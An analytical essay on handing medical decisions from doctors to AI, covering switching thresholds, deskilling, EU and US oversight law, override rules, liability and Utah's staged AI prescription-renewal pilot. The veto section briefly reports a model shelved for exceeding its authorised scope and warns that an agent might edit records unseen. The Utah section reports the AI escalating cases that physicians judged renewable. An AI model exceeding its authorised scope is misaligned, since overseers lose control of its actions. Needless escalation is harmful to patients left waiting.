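Amy Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS with trainee doctors at nine North American hospitals and published the results in 2014. Across 10,740 admissions of children, medical errors fell by 23% after the programme began, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Handoffs took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

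Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. But the study compared each hospital with its own past, without a control group over the same months, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine. The programme also included training, observation and feedback, so the checklist may account for only part of the improvement.

The hardest part of a handover to an AI is passing on knowledge that no one has written down, such as a bleeding patient's use of blood thinners. A radiologist may know that the patient moved during the scan, or that a suspicious shadow is an old scar that another hospital has already investigated. The doctor should enter the fact ("takes warfarin") rather than her conclusion ("needs admission"), because an AI may just repeat the conclusion, as GPT-4 did with physicians' diagnoses.

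Entering the fact helps only if the AI has an input for it. A program that takes only the image as input cannot use a note about the scar, so the hospital would have to add an input or leave such scans to doctors.

Asking the AI to repeat the information is also a weak check of whether the information affects its answers, since a language model can restate a fact and still give it no weight. A better check is to remove the fact from some test cases and see whether the answer changes when it should.

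### Keeping authority from flipping back and forth

Suppose doctors and the AI are equally good at reading implant scans, but the hospital doesn't know this. Each month it estimates the difference in their error rates from 500 scans, with a standard error of two percentage points. If the hospital gives authority to whichever did better that month, authority will switch about every other month by chance alone.

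Separate thresholds for the handover and the return prevent most unnecessary changes of authority. If the AI must lead by four points to gain authority and trail by four to lose it, the chance of a change in any month is about 2.3%, which amounts to about one change every three and a half years. But separate thresholds also delay necessary returns. If the AI became three points worse than the doctors, the return would take just over three months on average, and the delay would cause about 50 extra errors. Where the AI's mistakes could be disastrous, the hospital should set the return threshold closer to zero than the handover threshold.

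A minimum holding period limits how often authority can change, regardless of the estimates. It should delay only handovers to the AI, because forcing a hospital to keep a failing AI in charge until the end of the quarter would be dangerous. The last step of Regulation 157 has a simple version of this rule: the driver gets control at once but can't give it back until she has restarted the engine.

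The hospital can also estimate how many errors each switch causes. Suppose a change of authority causes 20 extra errors while staff adjust, and the AI is two percentage points more accurate, which prevents ten errors a month on 500 scans. The handover then reduces total errors only if the AI keeps that lead for more than two months, or more than four if the hospital expects to switch back later.

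### A model of switching by mutual agreement

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives such thresholds from the costs of switching. In its model, Flip-Team, a human and a machine share a goal, and only one is in control at a time. Control passes from the human to the machine only if both ask for it. When the machine is in control, the two can agree to return control to the human, or the human can try to take it back without the machine's agreement, which succeeds with probability *p*.

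Let *D* be the future cost that human control would save compared with machine control. It is negative if the machine would do better. Let *h* be the cost to the human of asking for a switch and *a* the cost to the machine. The model's cost tables then imply the following choices:

- With the human in control, a handover is worthwhile if the machine would save more than *h* + *a*.
- With the machine in control, the human gains *pD* on average by trying to take over alone and pays *h*. An attempt is worthwhile if *D* is more than *h*/*p*.
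- An agreed return always succeeds but costs *h* + *a*. It is better than trying alone if *D* is more than *a*/(1 − *p*).

Banik and Hovakimyan use *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2. If *p* is 0.7, authority passes to the machine once machine control would save more than 0.5. The human tries to take it back alone if human control would save between 0.43 and 0.67, and the two agree on a return if it would save more. If the machine would save less than 0.5, or the human less than 0.43, authority stays where it is. If *p* is below *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 here, trying alone is never the best choice, and the machine should help with the return instead of relying on an inattentive human to force it.

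They tested the model on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height within three seconds.

| Who was in control | Total cost | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
| Human whenever the error exceeded one threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the human's and 11% lower than the machine's. Banik and Hovakimyan claim 35% and 47% in their conclusion, but their results don't support those figures. They blame the single threshold's poor result partly on unnecessary switches. But the single threshold switched about half as often as Flip-Team, so the timing of its switches probably mattered more than their number.

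The "human" in this test was also a computer program, and Flip-Team was given in advance the values *p* would take during the flight. In real use, Banik and Hovakimyan would estimate *p* from how often a person takes over unprompted. That confuses willingness with ability, because a driver who rarely intervenes because the car drives well would get a low *p*, even if she could take over perfectly whenever she tried.

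The bigger difficulty is that both parties in the model agree on who would do better. Doctors who wrongly believe they are better than the AI might veto a handover that would help patients, or take authority back the next morning. Requiring mutual agreement would also rule out the F-16's automatic pull-up, because an unconscious pilot can't agree to it. A hospital could instead ask the department to agree in advance to a handover rule and to the evidence that would end it. Individual doctors could still take back a case on their own in an emergency.

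### Taking authority back

How much time doctors have to prepare to take back decisions depends on the reason for the return. If the AI crashes, they have none. If the hospital left doctors only the 1,500 implant scans each quarter and let the AI decide the other 8,500, an outage would raise the doctors' load to almost seven times its usual level. They could not keep up, and rushing would add errors. Most scans can wait during an outage, but the hospital needs to decide beforehand which ones can't.

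Drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change, usually leaves days or weeks to prepare. But by the time monitoring detects it, the AI may have been making extra errors for months. The doctors then need to know which decisions the AI made in that period so they can review those most likely to be harmful, such as scans it passed as normal in high-risk patients.

If a case is unfamiliar, only that case needs to go back to the doctor. The doctor needs to know why it came back, since "outside the range of the training data" calls for a different response from "image incomplete". Mavridou and colleagues similarly argue that notice of a robot failure should give the type and severity of the fault. They also cite guidance that an early warning of failure should give a person enough time to adjust.

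If the AI restarts overnight after an outage and its answers automatically become final again, doctors may not realise that they no longer make the final decision. One of the standards in Mavridou and colleagues' collection requires a deliberate restart after a robot fails. A hospital should likewise treat the AI's recovery as a new handover, with its own announcement and confirmation.

### Whether doctors can still do the work

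Returning authority to humans helps only if they are more accurate than the failing AI. Suppose the hospital's doctors were right on 90% of scans at the handover but have slipped to 86% through lack of practice. If the AI drops from 92% to 88%, it is worse than the doctors were at the handover but still more accurate than they are now, so returning authority to them would add errors. The hospital therefore has to base the return threshold on the doctors' current accuracy, which it can learn only by testing them without the AI.

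The best-known evidence that such a decline can happen comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible polyps. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

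The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Critics pointed out that the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 against 795 counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill.

Another result from the study supports these doubts. Doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it in the first. Earlier trials had mostly found that AI raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. The AI may still have contributed, because doctors used to its prompts may have searched the screen less actively without them, which would be a loss of attention more than of skill.

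Even if the AI caused the whole fall, the figure may not apply to a full handover, because these doctors were still doing every examination themselves. Doctors who had stopped reading routine scans would get much less practice and might lose more skill.

### Keeping people able to take over

The Polish study gives little support for regular practice without the AI as a remedy. Doctors did almost half of the colonoscopies in the second period without AI, so they had plenty of unaided practice, but their detection rate fell anyway. Either practice alone doesn't prevent the decline, or the AI didn't cause it.

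A study of airline pilots suggests that doctors should practise making whole decisions unaided, including what to look for and when to order another test. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

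Doctors can practice reading scans without getting decision authority back. They make five more errors than the AI per 100 routine scans, so letting them decide 500 such scans a quarter for practice would add about 25 errors. If they instead read the same scans first, without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI's answer remained final, the practice would add no errors except where it took time from other patients. The hospital would also get an up-to-date measure of their accuracy. However, doctors may concentrate less when their answer doesn't count, and with 20 doctors, each would read only about two practice scans a week, which may be too few to maintain the skill.

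The hospital could make those few scans more useful by choosing difficult ones with known answers and giving feedback on each. It could also rehearse an outage to test whether doctors know which scans to read first, as well as whether they can read them. Limiting unaided reading to four or five doctors would give each enough practice, but would leave fewer people to call on in a long outage. If the doctors are still less accurate unaided than a degraded AI, authority should go elsewhere, such as to an earlier version of the software that still works or to readers at another hospital.

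## Shifting authority while humans keep the formal right to decide

The law may not allow an AI to make the final decision, even when a hospital has good evidence for a handover and a sound plan for it. How much authority the hospital can transfer then depends on whether the law requires a human to decide or only requires that a human be able to intervene.

### Rules that require a human to be able to intervene

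Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), a medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the device. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such a system so that its overseers can stop it and can decide, "in any particular situation", not to use it or to "otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output". For most systems, though, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each answer, so it wouldn't by itself prevent a hospital from letting the AI's answer stand unless someone objects.

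The article gives these powers only to the people assigned to oversight, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". A hospital could therefore argue that it may let a few senior radiologists make overrides for their department, or require doctors to give a reason first. A rule that allowed overrides only on listed grounds would be harder to reconcile with the article's phrase "in any particular situation". Courts couldn't have tested these readings yet, because the duties don't apply yet.

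The EU postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Medical devices may drop out of the high-risk rules before then. The political deal of May 2026 kept them in, which disappointed the industry association MedTech Europe (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). But a separate proposal to reform medical-device law, which is not yet law, would stop the rules from applying to them directly, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, from the German inspection bodies' association TÜV-Verband, objects that human oversight would be among the duties lost unless the Commission restored them through secondary legislation. On 3 December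 2026, the European Parliament's health committee supported removing overlapping requirements but also wanted rules on human supervision of high-risk devices in health institutions (Calea Europeană, *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*).

### Rules that require a human to decide

The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This makes accepting the AI's answer harder than rejecting it.

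Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies more widely. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation needs safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, and a contract alone isn't enough.

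A doctor's signature may not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, because European regulators' guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An AI that formally only advises can therefore be the decision-maker in law, and a hospital whose doctors approve nearly all of an AI's recommendations could face the same argument. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR, so a hospital would need to check the current text.

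Several US states reserve certain decisions for professionals. Since 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed physician or another qualified professional, not an AI, make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas bars automated systems from making such adverse decisions, even in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgment. Illinois bars therapists from letting an AI make therapeutic decisions on its own.

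The California and Texas insurance laws restrict decisions against the patient, so an insurer there could let an AI approve treatment while people still decide every refusal. But requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee that the person will give it much thought. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, helped by software, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

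US federal law gives companies a further reason to keep some AI in an advisory role. Software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it only informs a doctor and lets her check the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses scans doesn't qualify. Under the Food and Drug Administration's 2022 interpretation, which Price (2024) describes in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, exempt software also can't be for time-critical decisions or give only one recommendation, because people would tend to defer to it. In 2026 the agency relaxed the second condition for cases with only one appropriate option. Price objects that the exemption assumes a doctor with the time, training and inclination to check, when doctors are short of time and may just pick the first recommendation on the list.

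### How far a hospital can restrict overrides

A hospital has several options between leaving everything to the doctor and leaving everything to the AI. The table orders them by how much authority they move to the AI.

| Arrangement | Harmful overrides it stops | Helpful overrides it may also stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises and the doctor decides | none | none | the doctor's time on every case |
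| AI's answer stands unless the doctor changes it | those that come from mild doubt | those a busy doctor never gets round to | doctors may stop looking |
| Override with a written reason | those the doctor can't justify | sound judgments that are hard to put into words | writing and reading the reasons |
| Override with a second clinician's agreement | those a colleague recognises as wrong | urgent ones, and ones where the colleague shares the AI's mistake | a second reading and a delay |
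| Override only on listed grounds | second guesses based on the same evidence | corrections of a misread image, and unforeseen problems | keeping the list up to date |
| AI decides and a human reviews later | all of them until the review | those that can't wait | harm done before the review |

If the law requires a human to decide, the hospital probably can't use the later arrangements, because a doctor who can't depart from the AI's answer isn't deciding. The hospital has more options if the law requires only that a human be able to intervene.

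To compare the arrangements, suppose one of them lets through a share *g* of the doctors' right overrides and a share *b* of their wrong ones. In the scan example, the AI alone makes 800 errors and the doctors' 800 overrides include 340 right ones and 460 wrong ones, so the total number of errors is

800 − 340*g* + 460*b*

Blocking half of all overrides at random would reduce errors from 920 under free overriding to 860, but only by making a harmful practice less common. Because wrong overrides outnumber right ones 460 to 340, right ones must be more than 1.35 times as likely to get through for the remaining overrides to do good on balance. A hospital should therefore compare the errors under each restriction with those of the AI alone, as well as with those before the restriction.

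#### Advice and defaults

When the AI only advises, the hospital relies on doctors to use its advice well. Price describes an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato in which physicians received explanations of an AI's recommendations. Physicians who got a lot of accurate information did better than the AI alone. Those who got a small amount of accurate information, or a lot that was only somewhat accurate, did worse. A hospital could try better explanations before it restricts doctors, but poor explanations could add errors.

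When the AI's answer is the default, it takes effect unless the doctor changes it. Defaults can have a large effect even when overriding them takes one click. Mitesh Patel and colleagues (2016) reported that a US health system changed its software to prescribe the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box, and the share of generic prescriptions rose from about 75% to 98%. Because generic drugs are nearly always a good choice, the study doesn't show whether a default prevents the harmful overrides rather than the useful ones. A default that takes effect without human review could also count as a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

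#### A written reason

Having to write down a reason makes doctors consider whether they have one, and lets colleagues see it. Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested this in a randomised trial at 47 US primary-care practices. When doctors prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help, the software asked for a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of such visits. It also fell at practices without any prompt, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the prompt accounts for about seven percentage points of the 18-point drop.

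This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the trial concerned guidelines and measured visits for which researchers already considered antibiotics wrong. When 42.5% of overrides are right, a prompt that makes doctors hesitate could also stop many of the right ones.

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation if they gave a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Lenient decisions in these cases rose by about half. The law also made each defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) a compulsory part of the court officer's telephone call to the judge, where it had previously been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, and attributes most of the rise to the recommendation itself. Some of the effect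 attributed to the recommendation may come from having to give a reason, because the same law introduced both.

Before the law, judges had set lenient bail in only 32% of cases, so even after that share rose by half, they were still rejecting roughly half of the recommendations. Megan Stevenson, who studied the same law, found that its effects eroded as judges returned to their old habits. "Flight risk" is also a poor reason for rejecting a recommendation, because the algorithm's score already covered the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, and a judge who gave this reason was only disagreeing with the score. A useful form would have the doctor or judge state what they know that the AI doesn't.

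#### A second clinician or a listed ground

A second clinician can stop an override that the first doctor sincerely believes in. Suppose in the scan example she agrees with 90% of the right overrides and 60% of the wrong ones. Errors then fall to 770, which is 30 fewer than the AI alone makes. The hospital treats 100 readings as equivalent to two errors, so the 800 second readings offset 16 of those 30, or about half of the gain. The second clinician should read the scan before she learns what her colleague thinks, or she may simply agree.

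Hospitals already have a similar rule for some antibiotics, which doctors can prescribe only with a specialist's approval. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Peter Davey found that restrictions can improve prescribing, but also some low-quality evidence that they delay treatment and damage trust between specialists and other doctors. Requiring a colleague's approval for overrides could cause the same problems, especially at night, when the only colleague available may be junior or busy.

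Overrides can also be limited to a list of permitted grounds, which doesn't require a colleague. The most obvious ground is a fact the AI did not have, such as a patient's use of blood thinners. Suppose 100 of the 340 right overrides and 40 of the 460 wrong ones rest on such facts. Allowing only those overrides would reduce errors to 740. It would stop 420 wrong overrides but also 240 right ones, such as when a doctor sees that the AI has mistaken a rib for a tumour. The doctor has no new fact to report, because the AI had the same image and misread it.

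Such strict rules can cause harm in practice. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) randomised 1,981 US clinicians in a trial of an alert that almost completely blocked orders for two drugs that interact dangerously. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because treatment was delayed for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The alert applied a fixed rule about drugs, so we can't infer from the trial how often an AI would block a good override. But the trial does show that a rule can succeed by its main measure and still harm patients its designers did not have in mind.

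Doctors might accept a limited right to override an AI more readily than a ban on overrides. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. A hospital could similarly let doctors move a patient up or down one place in a queue, though a yes-or-no diagnosis doesn't allow such a small adjustment.

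#### Review after the AI has decided

If the AI's decision takes effect first and a human reviews it later, the reviewer has more time and may have new test results. This suits decisions that the hospital can easily reverse, such as the date of a routine appointment, but not decisions about a scan for bleeding in the brain, because a correct override the next morning could come too late.

Reviewing decisions only on request would miss many errors. The health-policy organisation KFF found that in 2023, patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the treatment requests that private Medicare insurers had refused. Almost 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other refusals were probably sounder on average, but many must have been wrong too. Most of these refusals may have had nothing to do with AI. The problem would be worse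 with scans, because a patient whose tumour the AI has missed doesn't know there is anything to appeal. The hospital itself would have to choose which cases to review.

### What doctors risk by following or rejecting the AI

A doctor also has to think about what will happen to her if she turns out to be wrong. Albright offers a simple model of this for judges. A judge expects blame if she releases someone who then commits an offence or misses court, and some blame if she sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail. She sets money bail if

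probability of misconduct × blame for it > probability of detention × blame for it

Suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail, and the judge gets ten times as much blame for misconduct as for detention. She then sets money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 5%. If a recommendation to release shifts half of her blame for misconduct to the legislature, the threshold rises to 10%. She then releases more people without having learned anything new about them.

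Kentucky fits this explanation, because judges there already had access to the risk levels. Judges learned almost nothing new from the risk level of people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, yet the share of lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points. A hospital that records an AI recommendation next to every decision may therefore change what doctors do even if the recommendations don't persuade them.

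#### How jurors judge doctors

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the abnormality, and the radiologist rejected its answer | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
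| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |

Jurors judged radiologists who had disagreed with a correct AI considerably more harshly. When radiologists agreed with a wrong AI, jurors judged them as harshly, or nearly as harshly, as if they had used no AI. In the brain-bleed case, jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, so hospitals could make justified overrides less risky for doctors by publishing their AI's error rates.

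In an earlier experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on drug dosage and the patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting it gave doctors no similar advantage. Both experiments used short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation, so the percentages are a poor guide to verdicts in real trials.

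Fear of such verdicts could discourage correct overrides more than mistaken ones. Patients sue over missed disease far more often than over a false alarm. In the version of the scan example where the two errors are not equally bad, doctors were usually right when they dismissed disease that the AI had reported and usually wrong when they reported disease that it had not found. Liability would discourage the first kind of override and do little about the second, so a hospital can't count on malpractice law to replace an override rule.

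#### Whether malpractice law will push doctors to defer

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better than human diagnosis, courts will treat using it as part of the standard of care that malpractice law requires of doctors. At first a doctor and a machine may do best together because they make different mistakes. But as the machine improves, a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will have more trouble defending herself, and hospitals will have less reason to pay for her opinion.

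Froomkin and colleagues think medicine could get worse if machines make most diagnoses, because future training data would then consist largely of the machines' own output, and doctors might no longer be able to audit it. They therefore propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by physicians.

The timing of this pressure is uncertain. Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that the law then had the opposite effect. A doctor is legally safest when she gives standard care, so she has reason to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway. The results of Tobia and colleagues partly support this, since standard care protected doctors. Both arguments could be right, with the pressure changing direction when following the AI becomes standard care.

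If the doctor's participation makes results worse, the proposed remedy of requiring it would protect training data and human skills but give today's patients worse care. Independent readings that don't change the patient's treatment could preserve much of the same information at less risk.

Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI that advises on antibiotics. All seven thought physicians should remain the decision-makers, and some gave their legal accountability as the reason. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but their reasoning suggests that doctors will resist if a hospital takes away their authority and leaves them with the liability.

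### When oversight exists only on paper

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they share two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's quality or recognise which of its outputs are wrong. Second, the policies legitimise algorithms that governments should not be using. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty system by pointing to the human who checks it, so neither the agency nor the vendor has to fix the system.

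This applies especially to restricted overrides. A hospital that requires a colleague's consent for every override could still tell patients that a doctor makes all decisions, which would be formally true but quite misleading.

People can catch an AI's errors, as the clinicians who made diagnoses from ear photographs often did, even though their overrides did harm on balance. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore overstates the case in claiming there is no evidence that the oversight in Article 14 works.

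Better working conditions would help humans oversee AI. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four requirements from Sterz and colleagues. An effective overseer has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, controls her own actions (which exhaustion can prevent, for instance) and is motivated to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, which left about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. A hospital that wants real oversight should therefore give doctors fewer cases and more time for each.

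Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification. A hospital can accept this argument and still favour a handover, because measuring the net value of overrides is one way to produce such evidence. But it should also tell patients who decides in practice.

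### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person who remains formally in charge can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash, although that part protects the human driver. Elish found this pattern in accidents such as the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which attention centred on the pilots' errors, although automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they faced.

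The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car had a similar legal outcome. An Uber test vehicle hit Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But people predictably fail at watching a car that nearly always drives itself, and Uber had chosen to rely on a person to do that.

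Restricted overrides could put doctors in the same position. If a doctor tries to reject the AI's answer but a colleague refuses consent, and the patient dies, the doctor's name may still be on the report. One remedy is to move liability together with authority. When its rules block an override, the hospital should record the doctor's objection and accept responsibility for the result. Regulators can require similar terms, as Utah has done in waivers that let AI systems take over some medical decisions. New EU product-liability rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 also cover software, so patients injured by a defective AI can claim against its maker. Even with these measures, a court or a newspaper could still blame the doctor.

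### The case for an unrestricted veto

Before a hospital limits a doctor's power to refuse an AI's decision, it needs to know more than how accurate the AI is. A test on 10,000 scans measures how often the AI answers one question correctly, but not whether an AI that can also order tests or edit records will do things that nobody authorised. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A system can be excellent at its task and still exceed its authority, so a low error rate alone doesn't justify giving up the human veto.

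Other arguments favor a free veto. Nobody can list every ground for an override in advance, and the cases missing from the list may be the worst ones. A software fault can also repeat a mistake on thousands of patients before anyone notices it in the statistics, while a doctor with a free veto can refuse the first time something looks absurd.

Doctors have responsibilities besides accuracy. Price points out that patients may want their doctor to put their individual outcomes ahead of the system's average performance, or may think that a decision by a machine harms their dignity. He also notes that physicians may want to stay in control to protect their prestige and job security, but this is a much weaker reason to accept overrides that harm patients.

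A veto over answers gives little protection against unauthorised actions, however, because a doctor who sees "no finding" on the screen may never learn that the system has edited a record. Limiting what the system can do is more reliable. Evidence from a scan reader that can only return "yes" or "no" can't justify trusting an agent with access to the hospital's records, because the agent has many more ways to exceed its scope.

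The hospital can also separate the right to stop the system from the right to replace one of its answers, which Article 14 lists as different powers. Any doctor who sees the AI behaving strangely should be able to stop it without getting a colleague's agreement or citing a permitted reason. Doctors are unlikely to use this power just because they disagree with the AI about one scan, since stopping the system sends everyone's cases back to the department.

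The objection based on dignity is the patient's to make. A hospital could let patients ask for a human decision and tell them how the error rates compare. That would respect the wishes of patients who care about having a human decide, without exposing everyone else to harmful overrides.

Unforeseen emergencies justify an exception to any restriction on overrides. An emergency override would take effect at once, and a colleague would review it within a few days. In the trial of the drug alert, such an override could have let doctors treat the four patients without delay. Some doctors would use it for ordinary disagreements, so the hospital should count emergency overrides separately and check how many were right. If most are wrong and none concerned an emergency, the department can tighten the rule. But it should hesitate to do so after only a few cases, because preventing one disaster could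 outweigh many ordinary mistakes.

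## Staged transfers of authority in medicine

Limits on overriding an AI are still rare in medicine, but several services have begun to hand decisions to AI in stages, moving to each new stage only when evidence from the previous one supports it. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled some renewals there, and the state judges it mainly by how often physicians agree with it. Researchers in breast screening and eye care have had a better check, because they could find out which patients had the disease.

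### What Utah allows the AI to do

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. It did so for Doctronic in October 2025, in a 12-month agreement published as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, including vitamin D, antidepressants and blood thinners.

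A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. If they conflict, or the case looks complicated, it sends the case to a physician.

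The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can refer any renewal back to one. The agreement sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Cases | Physician review | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | first 250 patients | every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| Two | next 1,000 patients | every renewal, afterwards | the same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
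| Three | everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | the same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

The agreement sets no passing score for any of these measures. It originally allowed the pilot to move to phase two after processing 250 patients, however often the physicians had disagreed with the AI. The state has since tightened the rule. According to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. The state also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

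Counting cases by drug group is a clear improvement, because 250 sound renewals of allergy tablets show almost nothing about renewals of blood thinners. But the figure of 250 sets how many cases are needed without setting what result they must show, and the decision rests on the office's judgment.

The rules for going back are weaker. The office or the company can end the agreement at any time for any reason, after which the ordinary law applies again, and the office can amend the protocol. But the agreement doesn't specify any event, such as a serious injury or a drop in the agreement rate, that would return a group of drugs from phase two to phase one. Without such a rule, the office has to negotiate the return while patients are still getting renewals.

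### Results so far

The state published results after five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. For every 1,000 cases, they work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, mostly to get more information |
| Escalate to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, because the AI was too cautious |

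The reported 91% agreement applies only to cases where the AI recommended renewal. Across both rows, physicians agreed with the AI 85% of the time, and the AI was more cautious than the physician in more than half of the disagreements. The state called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, but it can harm a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for a physician.

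About three months after the launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements it analysed as minor to moderate at worst. Both findings are mildly reassuring, but Doctronic was rating its own system, and a patient harmed by a renewal may never realise that the renewal was the cause.

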